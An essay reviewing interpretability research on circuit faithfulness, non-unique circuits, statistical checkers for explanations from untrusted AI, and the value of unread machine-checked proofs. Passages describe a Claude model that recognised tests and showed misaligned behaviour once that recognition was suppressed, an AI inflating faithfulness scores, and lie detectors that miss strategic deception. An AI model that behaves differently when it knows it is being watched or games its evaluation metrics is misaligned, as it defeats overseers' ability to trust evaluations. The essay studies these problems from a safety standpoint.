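*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) lists six choices an analyst has to make before testing a circuit for this task, such as whether to ablate whole components or single connections, what to replace the removed values with, and whether to ablate at every word or only at some. Seven earlier studies had each used a different combination. Seemingly minor changes often altered a circuit's faithfulness score considerably, so the score partly reflects the analyst's choices.

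In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) measured how much such choices affect the conclusion. EU law requires companies to document how their high-risk AI systems work, and Mahale wanted to know whether two competent analysts using the same software would file compatible descriptions of the same system. Mahale ran 15,840 combinations of settings, all taken from published work, on the name task in GPT-2 small. Just under half, 7,561, produced a circuit that met the study's threshold. A fixed program turned each of these circuits into a short claim about where most of the computation happens (in early, middle or late layers) and how many components take part.

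Two of these claims picked at random differed 73.2% of the time. The most common claim (41.1%) was that the behaviour involves many components, mainly in the early layers. The next most common (28.5%) was that it involves a few components, mainly in the late layers. The median pair of circuits shared 4% of all the connections found in either circuit. At that level of overlap, two circuits of 200 connections each would have about 15 in common, compared with about one for two random circuits of the same size.

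Much of the disagreement comes from differences in circuit size, as Mahale's other comparisons show:

| Circuits compared | Pairs of claims that differ |
|---|---|
| All circuits | 73.2% |
| Circuits chosen with the same measure of faithfulness | 59.4% |
| Circuits of the same size | 27.5% |
| Circuits of the same size, comparing only the layers named | 27.1% |
| Random circuits of the same size | 42.3% |

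The circuits are therefore more consistent than random ones, so the search must be finding something. But the 27.5% figure makes the search look more reliable than it is, because it includes circuits with 5,000 or more connections. Those all led to the same claim, and so did random circuits that large. Among circuits of 20 to 200 connections, 34% to 58% of pairs led to different claims, compared with 64% to 73% for random circuits.

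The study covers one model and one task, and Mahale has not yet run a planned replication on a second model. It also includes circuits that are poor explanations, and two poor explanations can be expected to differ. A third of the claims came from circuits with just ten connections, and at some sizes the average accuracy was 51%, barely better than guessing.

But accurate circuits also differ. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, searched GPT-2 for a circuit that does the name task, then searched again with a penalty for reusing connections. They found two circuits, each with over 1,100 connections, that were both right on every test sentence but overlapped by 4.1%. Across 20 searches, only 11 connections appeared in every circuit.

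They explain this by treating the model's answer as a sum of many small contributions. If the right name scores well above the others, many different subsets of the contributions are enough to put it first.

Appearing in all 20 circuits is a strict test, though. If each search had an 80% chance of including a given connection, the chance that all 20 did would be only about 1%. Chen and colleagues also found three connections that mattered together, though none was essential on its own. The three got 86.7% of the sentences right without the rest of the model. Deleting any one of them from the full model made almost no difference, but deleting any two cut its accuracy to about 31%.

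### Different circuits, one mechanism

Jingcheng Niu, who worked on that study, also co-wrote a more reassuring one. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) argue that circuits can look different and still carry out the same computation. They used a copying task in which a model sees a sequence such as A B C D, then some unrelated words, then A B C, and has to continue with D. They searched for circuits using rarer words, more common words and a mixture of the two in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion weights, and found 75 circuits. In the largest model, two circuits found with the same group of words overlapped by only 38.5% on average.

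Connections found with only one group of words helped the other groups 81% to 97% as much as their own group. If rare and common words used different mechanisms, the connections found only with rare words should have helped mainly with rare words. In the four larger models, the connections found for at least three of the five groups recovered at least 99% of the full circuits' performance.

Bayat Makou and colleagues also took activations from a run on one group of words and inserted them into a run on another. In the four larger models, the output followed the inserted activations at least 94% of the time. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, they trained small models to follow one rule after one cue and a different rule after another cue. The same tests correctly found two mechanisms in these models.

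In the largest model, circuits found with common words transferred less well to sequences of rare words and were correct on only 72% of them. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this to the circuits' smaller size.

The agreement between circuits is also weaker evidence for their claim than it looks. In the four larger models, pairs of circuits agreed on whether an example was right or wrong 78% to 93% of the time. But the circuits were on average 88% to 96% accurate, and circuits that accurate would agree about 79% to 92% of the time even if their mistakes were unrelated. Mahale corrected for chance agreement in GPT-2 and found almost no agreement beyond it, with a score of 0.015 on a scale where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The case for a single mechanism therefore depends mainly on the shared connections and the swapped activations.

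### Are groups of neurons unique?

In 2026 the company Goodfire reported that removing 18 neurons from a language model changed its answer to a riddle about *The Lion King* from "Scar" to "Simba". *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, November 2026) examined whether other neurons could do the same. Yavuz gave three smaller models two-step questions, such as who killed the father of the film's main character. The first step leads to Simba and the second to Scar. For each question, Yavuz selected 12 neurons and set them to the values they take when the model answers only the first step. This usually changed the answer to "Simba", or to the first-step answer for other questions, while changing 12 random neurons never did.

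Yavuz tested all 4,096 subsets of a group of twelve neurons. For many questions, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change the answer. Among the questions for which the full group could change the answer, this was true of 3 out of 10 for Qwen3-1.7B, 7 out of 10 for Llama-3.2-1B and 7 out of 8 for Gemma-3-1B.

It happened more often when the original answer had won narrowly, on 13 of 15 such questions compared with 4 of the other 13. Yavuz chose the cutoff for a narrow win after seeing some of the data, so the pattern needs testing on new data, but it makes sense because more subsets can overturn a narrow lead. Chen's circuits have to preserve the answer, so more of them can succeed when the lead is wide. In both cases, the number of rival circuits depends partly on how confident the model is.

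Yavuz's results also suggest that comparing selected neurons with random ones isn't enough to show that the selected neurons store an answer. In a separate test on questions about capital cities, setting 12 selected neurons to zero cut the right answer's lead by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. But the 12 neurons had nearly the same values for every question, and replacing their values with those from a different question changed almost nothing.

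Researchers can sometimes find a unique circuit by asking a coarser question. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied which attention heads carry the answer in the name task. They replaced the heads' outputs at the last word with outputs from a sentence with a different answer, and checked whether the model switched to that answer. In each of five models that have GPT-2 small's design and differ only in their random starting points, exactly one of the 10,296 possible pairs of heads made the model switch more than 90% of the time. In GPT-2 small, no pair did, and three heads were necessary. These results show which heads carry the answer at the last word, but not how the model computes it.

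### What would reconcile the results?

These findings conflict less than they seem to, because researchers have counted different things as the same mechanism. *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) has a definition that could help, although it concerns a different kind of model. Roughly, evidence identifies a model *up to equivalence* if:

Any two models that predict the same data have the same meaning for the purpose at hand, even if they differ in other ways.

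Someone has to decide which differences matter before applying this. The two XOR circuits are equivalent if only the answers matter, but not if the intermediate steps matter too.

A useful experiment would be to run Bayat Makou's tests on Mahale's most accurate circuits. Perhaps GPT-2 reads the names in its early layers and selects one in its late layers, and the analysts' settings only determine which part of this process they notice. If so, the circuits should work together and have interchangeable activations. If they fail the tests, the analysts really disagree about how the model works.

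A stricter target would also exclude some rivals. Using one search method, Chen and colleagues found that circuits that only had to rank the right name above the wrong one overlapped by as little as 6.4%. When the circuits had to match the model's probabilities for every possible next word, the lowest overlap rose to 34%, though the circuits became about 50% larger. The XOR network shows why this helps. Each of its two circuits outputs ½ where the full network outputs 1, so if the outputs had to match exactly, both would fail and only the circuit with all four units would pass.

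### Accounts from an untrusted source

Lean's kernel rejects an invalid proof whoever wrote it, so people can accept proofs from an AI they do not trust. They could also accept such an AI's explanations of neural networks if a bad explanation could not get a high faithfulness score. But an AI rewarded for high scores might find ways to raise them without improving its explanations.

Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) raised such scores in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* for a simpler kind of explanation, which highlights the words that supposedly led a program to its verdict on a text. One standard score measures how much the program's confidence falls when someone deletes the highlighted words. But software can learn to recognise texts with missing words, because they look odd. Hsia and colleagues added a detector to a program that classifies film reviews, and made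 the program report low confidence whenever the highlighted words were missing. The score rose from 0.18 to 0.89, although the verdicts and highlights for complete reviews stayed the same. With the altered program, even words highlighted at random scored 0.65.

This trick alters the system being explained, and Hsia and colleagues did not try it on circuits. But ablation can also put a network into an unusual state that the network could learn to recognise. Mahale's four measures include the two that Hsia and colleagues inflated.

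A score can also fail because it doesn't test what the explanation claims. Anthropic's *natural language autoencoders* use one model to describe an activation in English and another to reconstruct the activation from the description. A closer reconstruction gets a higher score. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, object that a description can identify an activation but be wrong about what the activation does. A description might correctly state that an activation responds to words like "sorry", then falsely add that the model uses it to guess the reader's social class. If the first part is enough for the reconstruction, the second may not lower the score.

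Šekrst and Geld argue that a check must be able to refute the explanation and must be independent of what produced it. Reconstruction is not independent, because the two models train together and could in principle develop a private code. An intervention comes closer to meeting both conditions. In an experiment they cite, researchers thought Claude Haiku 3.5 found the capital of the state containing Dallas by first representing Texas. They replaced the features for Texas with features for California, and the model answered "Sacramento" instead of "Austin". Another answer of "Austin" would have counted against their explanation.

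He and colleagues have turned this kind of intervention into something fairly close to a kernel. It tests claims such as "at most three heads are enough to carry the answer more than 90% of the time". Any method, including an untrusted AI, can propose the heads. The checker then draws new pairs of sentences at random, swaps the heads' outputs and keeps a running score. A simplified version for a single proposal works like this:

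1. Start with a score of 1.
2. Each time the model switches to the other answer, multiply the score by 0.95/0.9, or about 1.06.
3. Each time it does not, multiply the score by 0.05/0.1, or ½.
4. Accept the claim if the score ever reaches 20.

If the true success rate is 90%, the average multiplier is 0.9 × (0.95/0.9) + 0.1 × ½ = 1, so the score does not grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. The chance is smaller for a lower success rate. Heads that always succeeded would pass after 56 tests. Multiple proposals share the starting score, and each is scored only on tests made after it was proposed, so a long search for a lucky result does not help.

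He and colleagues tested 223 such claims about seven models with up to 7.6 billion weights, and the checker accepted 220. Researchers more often measure success on a batch of prompts and see whether any set of heads scores above the threshold. For claims that were false by half a percentage point, this method gave the wrong verdict 38% of the time with 100 prompts and 16% with 2,000.

Unlike a kernel, this checker has a known chance of accepting a false claim, and its result applies only to the kind of sentences it samples. The claims are also narrow, because they state only that some set of heads is *enough*. A dishonest analyst of the XOR network could submit *p* and *q*, pass the corresponding test, and let everyone believe that *a* and *b* do nothing. To refute that belief, someone would have to test it as a separate claim, for example by deleting *p* and *q* and finding that every answer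 stays right.

Claims about what other parts of a network cannot do usually take more work to test. He and colleagues needed at most 45,000 interventions to show that some set of heads was enough, but 100,000 to 300,000 to show that no pair was. Even a proof that three heads are the minimum would not rule out that a different three would work just as well.

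## What an unread proof or account can be used for

People want a proof to show that a theorem is true and to explain why, and Computational Complexity's *The Purpose of Proofs* (2026) gives both as reasons for proving theorems. A proof that nobody has read can show only that the theorem is true. Whether that is enough depends on what people want to do with the theorem, and the same goes for an unread account of a network.

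### Two proofs about a party

At any party of six people, there are three who all know each other or three who are all strangers to each other. Six people form 15 pairs, and the two people in each pair either know each other or don't, so there are 2¹⁵, or 32,768, possible arrangements. A computer can check them all in a moment, and anyone who trusts the program then knows that the claim is true.

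Another proof starts with one guest, Anna. Either she knows at least three of the other five, or at least three of them are strangers to her. Suppose she knows three. If any two of those three know each other, those two and Anna all know each other. If no two of them do, the three are all strangers to each other. The other case works the same way, with acquaintances and strangers exchanged.

The second proof shows why six guests are enough, and people can adapt it. Similar reasoning shows that a large enough party always contains four mutual acquaintances or four mutual strangers, and the same is true for five or any other number. The computer check doesn't help with these larger cases. Eighteen guests are enough for four, but they form 153 pairs, so there are about 10⁴⁶ possible parties, far too many to check one by one.

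Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis currently resembles the computer check. The Lean and Mathlib communities declared "full confidence" in it a day after its release, but *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes Buzzard as saying that "we don't even know why the theorem is true".

Some mathematicians doubt that a checked proof is enough for them to know a result. Benjamin Friedman, a mathematician, writes in *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) that he believes claims verified in Lean, but that this is basically an appeal to authority. He doesn't think he knows a result until he has studied it and convinced himself. De Toffoli and Duede likewise value proofs because a person can, in principle, check one without taking anybody's word for it. But, as they admit, mathematicians constantly trust each other outside their own specialities, so by Friedman's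 standard most don't know most of the theorems they use.

### DeMillo and Lipton's objections

In 1979 the computer scientists Richard DeMillo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that a proof is part of a social process, in which mathematicians come to believe a theorem after reading its proof, criticising it, generalising it and using it in their own work. In *The Industrialization of Noise*, DeMillo and Lipton (2026) apply this argument to the 722 papers that OpenAI released in October 2026. They call the release pollution, because producing a proof now takes almost no effort while the attention needed to absorb one is as scarce as ever. They raise three objections to relying on machine-checked proofs, which they call specification, regress and utility.

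DeMillo and Lipton illustrate the trouble with specification using Euler's formula, which says that a solid with flat faces has V − E + F = 2, where V, E and F are the numbers of corners, edges and faces. A cube has 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. But a cube with a smaller cube hollowed out of its middle has 16 − 24 + 12 = 4, and for a picture frame the result is 0. Euler had not thought of such solids, and mathematicians took about a century to work out which solids the theorem applies to. DeMillo and Lipton expect formal definitions to contain similar surprises.

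A proof assistant would have helped Euler, because it would have rejected any proof of the formula if his definition had allowed hollow cubes. But it could not have determined which definition was worth studying. This objection therefore has some force for long new definitions, like those of the sporadic groups, but little for the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had been discussing for 167 years.

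The regress objection is that somebody has to check the checker. DeMillo and Lipton think a user must trust the AI's reasoning, its translation into Lean, the compiler, the kernel and the operating system. They cite Ken Thompson, who showed in 1984 that a compiler can add a back door to a program whose source code looks harmless. They also warn that a single false lemma in a shared library would make every statement provable.

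DeMillo and Lipton's list is too long. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) points out that nobody has to trust an AI's proposed proof, because the kernel will reject it if it is wrong. DeMillo and Lipton also attribute the false disproof of the Collatz conjecture to blind spots that Lean and Nanoda shared, but the bugs in the two programs were unrelated.

The remaining worry never goes away completely, but it also applies to proofs that people read, since an editor has to trust the referees. On the day Alpöge released his proof, Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft of a different proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. According to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026), readers using AI models reported problems in Masullo's draft within hours. People could read Masullo's proof, but they had much less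 reason to believe it than Alpöge's.

DeMillo and Lipton's best objection is about utility. Even if the statement is right and the checker is perfect, they ask, "So what?" Mathematicians value a proof because they can use its techniques on other problems, but an unreadable proof tells them only whether the statement has been verified.

### Removing the "if"

One objection is that knowing only that a theorem is true can still be very useful. Thousands of published results begin "if the Riemann hypothesis is true", and Alpöge's proof makes that condition unnecessary. DeMillo and Lipton reply that mathematicians don't go through the literature deleting "if" clauses, and that the interesting results were valid with the clause in place.

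Testing whether a number is prime shows how much the clause matters. If *n* is prime and *a* is any smaller positive whole number, then *a* raised to the power *n* − 1 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by *n*. For instance, 2¹⁴ leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 15, so 15 is not prime. Every odd number that isn't prime fails a stricter version of this test for some value of *a*. Gary Miller and Eric Bach showed that, *if* the generalised Riemann hypothesis is true, at least one such value is no larger than 2(ln *n*)². For a number with 100 digits, this means trying at most about 106,000 values.

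Until November 2026, people had to assume the hypothesis to conclude that a number that passed all these trials was prime. Alpöge's proof removed the need for that assumption, and nobody has to understand the proof to draw the conclusion.

In practice, though, very little has changed. Mathematicians found a different method in 2002 that doesn't need the hypothesis, and programmers had long been content to try 40 random values of *a*, which leaves at most a 1 in 10²⁴ chance that a composite number passes the test. So DeMillo and Lipton have a point about theorems that people already believed and acted on. But the value of learning only whether a theorem is true depends on how surprising the answer is. A verified disproof of the Riemann hypothesis would have been just as unreadable, and it would have undermined thousands of results that assume the hypothesis.

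Terence Tao of UCLA takes a position between the two. In *Mathematics in the age of AI*, Tao (2026) describes five stages in solving a problem: finding a proof, verifying it, explaining it, having other mathematicians digest and accept it, and working it into the standard theory, where the theorem gets "its right proof rather than its first proof". In August he warned that there might soon be a verified proof of a major result that nobody understood well enough to explain, and one appeared three months later. DeMillo and Lipton would not call it a proof, but on Tao's account it has passed the first two of the five stages.

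This seems the better description, because people can use the theorem while they work on the explanation. But Tao doesn't think the later stages will happen automatically. AI-written explanations can be so polished that the hard steps look as easy as the routine ones. As a young man he learned how Jean Bourgain thought by struggling through Bourgain's difficult papers.

### From the first proof to a readable one

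Work on explaining the Riemann proof began within days. Volunteers first tried deleting the code that the final theorems didn't use. According to Jay (2026), in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行*, this could save only about 8%, and the trimmed version never compiled. Sernau's team had to rewrite the proof to make it much shorter. They published a 76,000-line edition and another of about 300,000 lines that is easier to read and comes with a guide. Alpöge has since said that his figure of 250,000 pages for the prose version was a joke, and Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, gives its real length as 60,000 pages.

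The volunteers also found that the final argument is only 6.6% of the proof. Most of the rest develops theories that Mathlib lacked. In *Proofs, Programs, and Comprehensibility*, Letovsky (2026) suggests that a proof's readability depends largely on its length relative to a shared library of definitions and theorems. On that view, moving those theories into Mathlib would make the proof easier to understand even if the final argument stayed the same.

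People can already describe the outline. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) divides the argument into three steps:

1. A certain sum over the primes stays below a limit throughout suitable ranges of numbers.
2. If the zeta function had a zero with real part greater than ½, the sum could not stay below that limit.
3. The relevant zeros come in pairs that mirror each other around ½, so if there are none to the right, there are none to the left.

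Almost all the difficulty is in the first step, which nobody has yet written out for human readers. Rubinstein's 265-page draft guide reduces it to thirteen hypotheses but proves none of them outright. *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026), published on 2 December, gives a short derivation of the whole theorem but also leaves the key bound unproved. A gap like this would normally leave the theorem in doubt, but the Lean proof has already established that it is true, so mathematicians can publish a partial explanation without waiting to fill the gap.

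It is hard to predict how long the rest will take. Claude found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in July, as Smithsonian Magazine reported in *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*, and Tao published an explanation two days later. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects the process to take years for the Riemann proof.

The four-colour theorem shows that a first proof can become much shorter without becoming an explanation. About twenty years after Appel and Haken's proof, Robertson's team found a much simpler version, which Gonthier used as the basis of his formal proof. But after fifty years, the proof still needs a computer, and nobody has answered Stewart's complaint that it gives no reason why the theorem is true.

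### Do people want to understand the network?

Interpretability researchers disagree about which of the two to aim for. Leo Gao defends the ambitious aim of fully understanding how neural networks work. He compares testing a model from the outside to debugging a program with print statements, where each experiment gives a few clues and the overall picture can be misleading. A programmer who switches to a proper debugger often discovers several wrong assumptions at once. Gao also thinks that people who understand why a safety method works are more likely to know when it will stop working, which matters because future systems may be very different from present ones.

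He points to progress since 2022, when researchers published a circuit for the name task. That circuit left out the MLP layers and contained over two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each, more than 1,500 channels in all. Gao and his colleagues can now explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity using about half a dozen channels and neurons, and a person can often understand the result in a day. However, they do this by training new models with very few connections, not by explaining existing ones. Gao adds that every existing method still scores zero on the strictest tests of faithfulness devised so far.

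For Gao's purpose, an unread account would be a failure or at best raw material. It would resemble the list of 32,768 parties.

Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind has given up near-complete reverse engineering as its main goal. The team now picks a problem that matters for safety, finds a measurable task that stands in for it, and tries the simplest methods first. Its leading example comes from Anthropic, whose Claude Sonnet 4.5 model showed no misaligned behaviour on a set of tests but was good at recognising tests. Without a complete account of the model, Anthropic's researchers found a pattern in its activations associated with recognising tests, subtracted it, and saw misaligned behaviour in about 8% of cases.

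Nanda's team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, measuring progress by how much they lowered reconstruction error. Looking back, they could not say what a lower but nonzero error meant, or how low it would have to be. They now treat an account as a tool, and in principle nobody needs to have read it as long as it does well on a task that matters. The risk is then that the task is badly chosen. Their example is a lie detector that responds only when a model openly admits to lying, which would score very well on the wrong benchmark but miss a model that was deceiving people strategically.

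Other critics doubt that the explanation Gao wants exists. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott point out that an advanced model's weights fill terabytes, while an explanation a person can hold in mind is perhaps a kilobyte, about a billion times smaller. If a description that short captured what the model does, engineers could presumably have built a much smaller model. Shortening an explanation also tends to remove the unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

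One reply to Gao extended this to people who want to answer only one question. To be sure of the answer, they would have to show that nothing elsewhere in the network changes it, so they would still need the rest of the detail.

These are good arguments against a *readable* account of a whole model. They are much weaker against short accounts of single behaviours, which Gao's group has produced. They hardly apply to an unread account, which can include every unusual case. If the critics are right, people have to choose between an unread account and no complete account. Hendrycks and Hiscott would do without a complete account and study large-scale patterns in the model's activity instead.

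### Verdicts, predictions and warnings

An account that no one reads can still be useful, provided something checks it. It might give a verdict on whether the network is safe to release, a prediction of how often the network will fail, or a warning about a particular request. ARC's heuristic explanations, for example, are meant for a computer to use in this way. A warning needs less trust than the other two, because people can check it by looking at the request.

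Suppose a company uses an unread account to screen requests, of which one in 100,000 is harmful. The screening program flags 99% of the harmful requests and 0.1% of the harmless ones. Out of a million requests, it will flag about 10 harmful ones and 1,000 harmless ones. Only about 1% of the flagged requests are harmful, but people can feasibly read all 1,010 of them, which they couldn't do with the full million. If the account is badly wrong about what makes a request harmful, the people reading the flagged requests will probably notice.

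Nobody will notice what the program has missed, because nobody looks at the 999,000 or so requests it didn't flag. Leaving those requests unflagged amounts to classifying them as safe. The 99% figure is itself a claim about the account, and it may not hold for a kind of request that nobody tested. A verdict that the whole network is safe has the same problem on a larger scale, because it covers every request the network will ever receive.

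People can test some of an unread account's predictions directly, but not all of them. If the account predicts that a network will make a certain mistake once in a hundred uses, an afternoon of testing will show whether that is about right. If it predicts one catastrophic failure in a billion uses, people can't check the figure directly before they have to act on it. They can only judge it as they would a weather forecast, by the method's record on predictions they could check.

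DeMillo and Lipton's question has a better answer for networks than for theorems. Few people outside mathematics need to know whether the Riemann hypothesis is true. But an engineer who has to decide tonight whether to shut down a faulty system may need a reliable yes or no far more than an understanding of how the system works. That answer is hard to make reliable, and no check of an account of a large network comes close to the assurance that a proof assistant's kernel gives for a proof.

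### Can the explanation come later?

Mathematicians can rely on the Riemann hypothesis now and understand it later because its truth will not change in the meantime, but a company may replace a model within months. If an explanation took twenty years, as the simpler proof of the four-colour theorem did, it would describe a model that had been out of use for most of that time. The explanation might help an inquiry into an old accident, but it would have come too late to help prevent it.

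AI might shorten the wait. Sernau's team made the Riemann proof over 200 times shorter in five days. They could safely make such large changes because the kernels then confirmed that the new version proved exactly the same five theorems. Researchers who shorten an account of a network have no such test. They can measure whether the short version still predicts the network's behaviour to within some tolerance, but it may no longer do so in cases they didn't measure.

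Mathematicians can also choose among proofs of a theorem, whereas interpretability researchers have to describe the steps that a network actually takes, even if they are ugly. When Tao says that a theorem should eventually get its right proof, he means that people can discard the first one and look for whichever proof is clearest, since the theorem doesn't depend on how anyone first proved it. But if a network computes XOR by the clumsier of two methods, an account based on the more elegant method would be false, even though it would be easier to understand.

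Findings about one model may still apply to others. Gao hopes that researchers who study small models will find patterns that recur in larger ones, and that understanding one generation will make the next easier to understand. Interpretability would then have a shared library like the one Letovsky describes for mathematics. The evidence so far is mixed. Wu and colleagues' account of shuffling fitted only some of their networks that had learned the same task, and He and colleagues' models of a single design differed in how many heads they needed for the name task.

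The other possibility, if people can't choose a clearer account of the steps a network takes, is to train a different network to do the same job by clearer steps. This is roughly the purpose of Gao's models with few connections, and it is the closest thing in this field to looking for the right proof. Gao's target is an interpretable version of GPT-1, a model that OpenAI released in 2018, and Gao thinks this approach could reach it.
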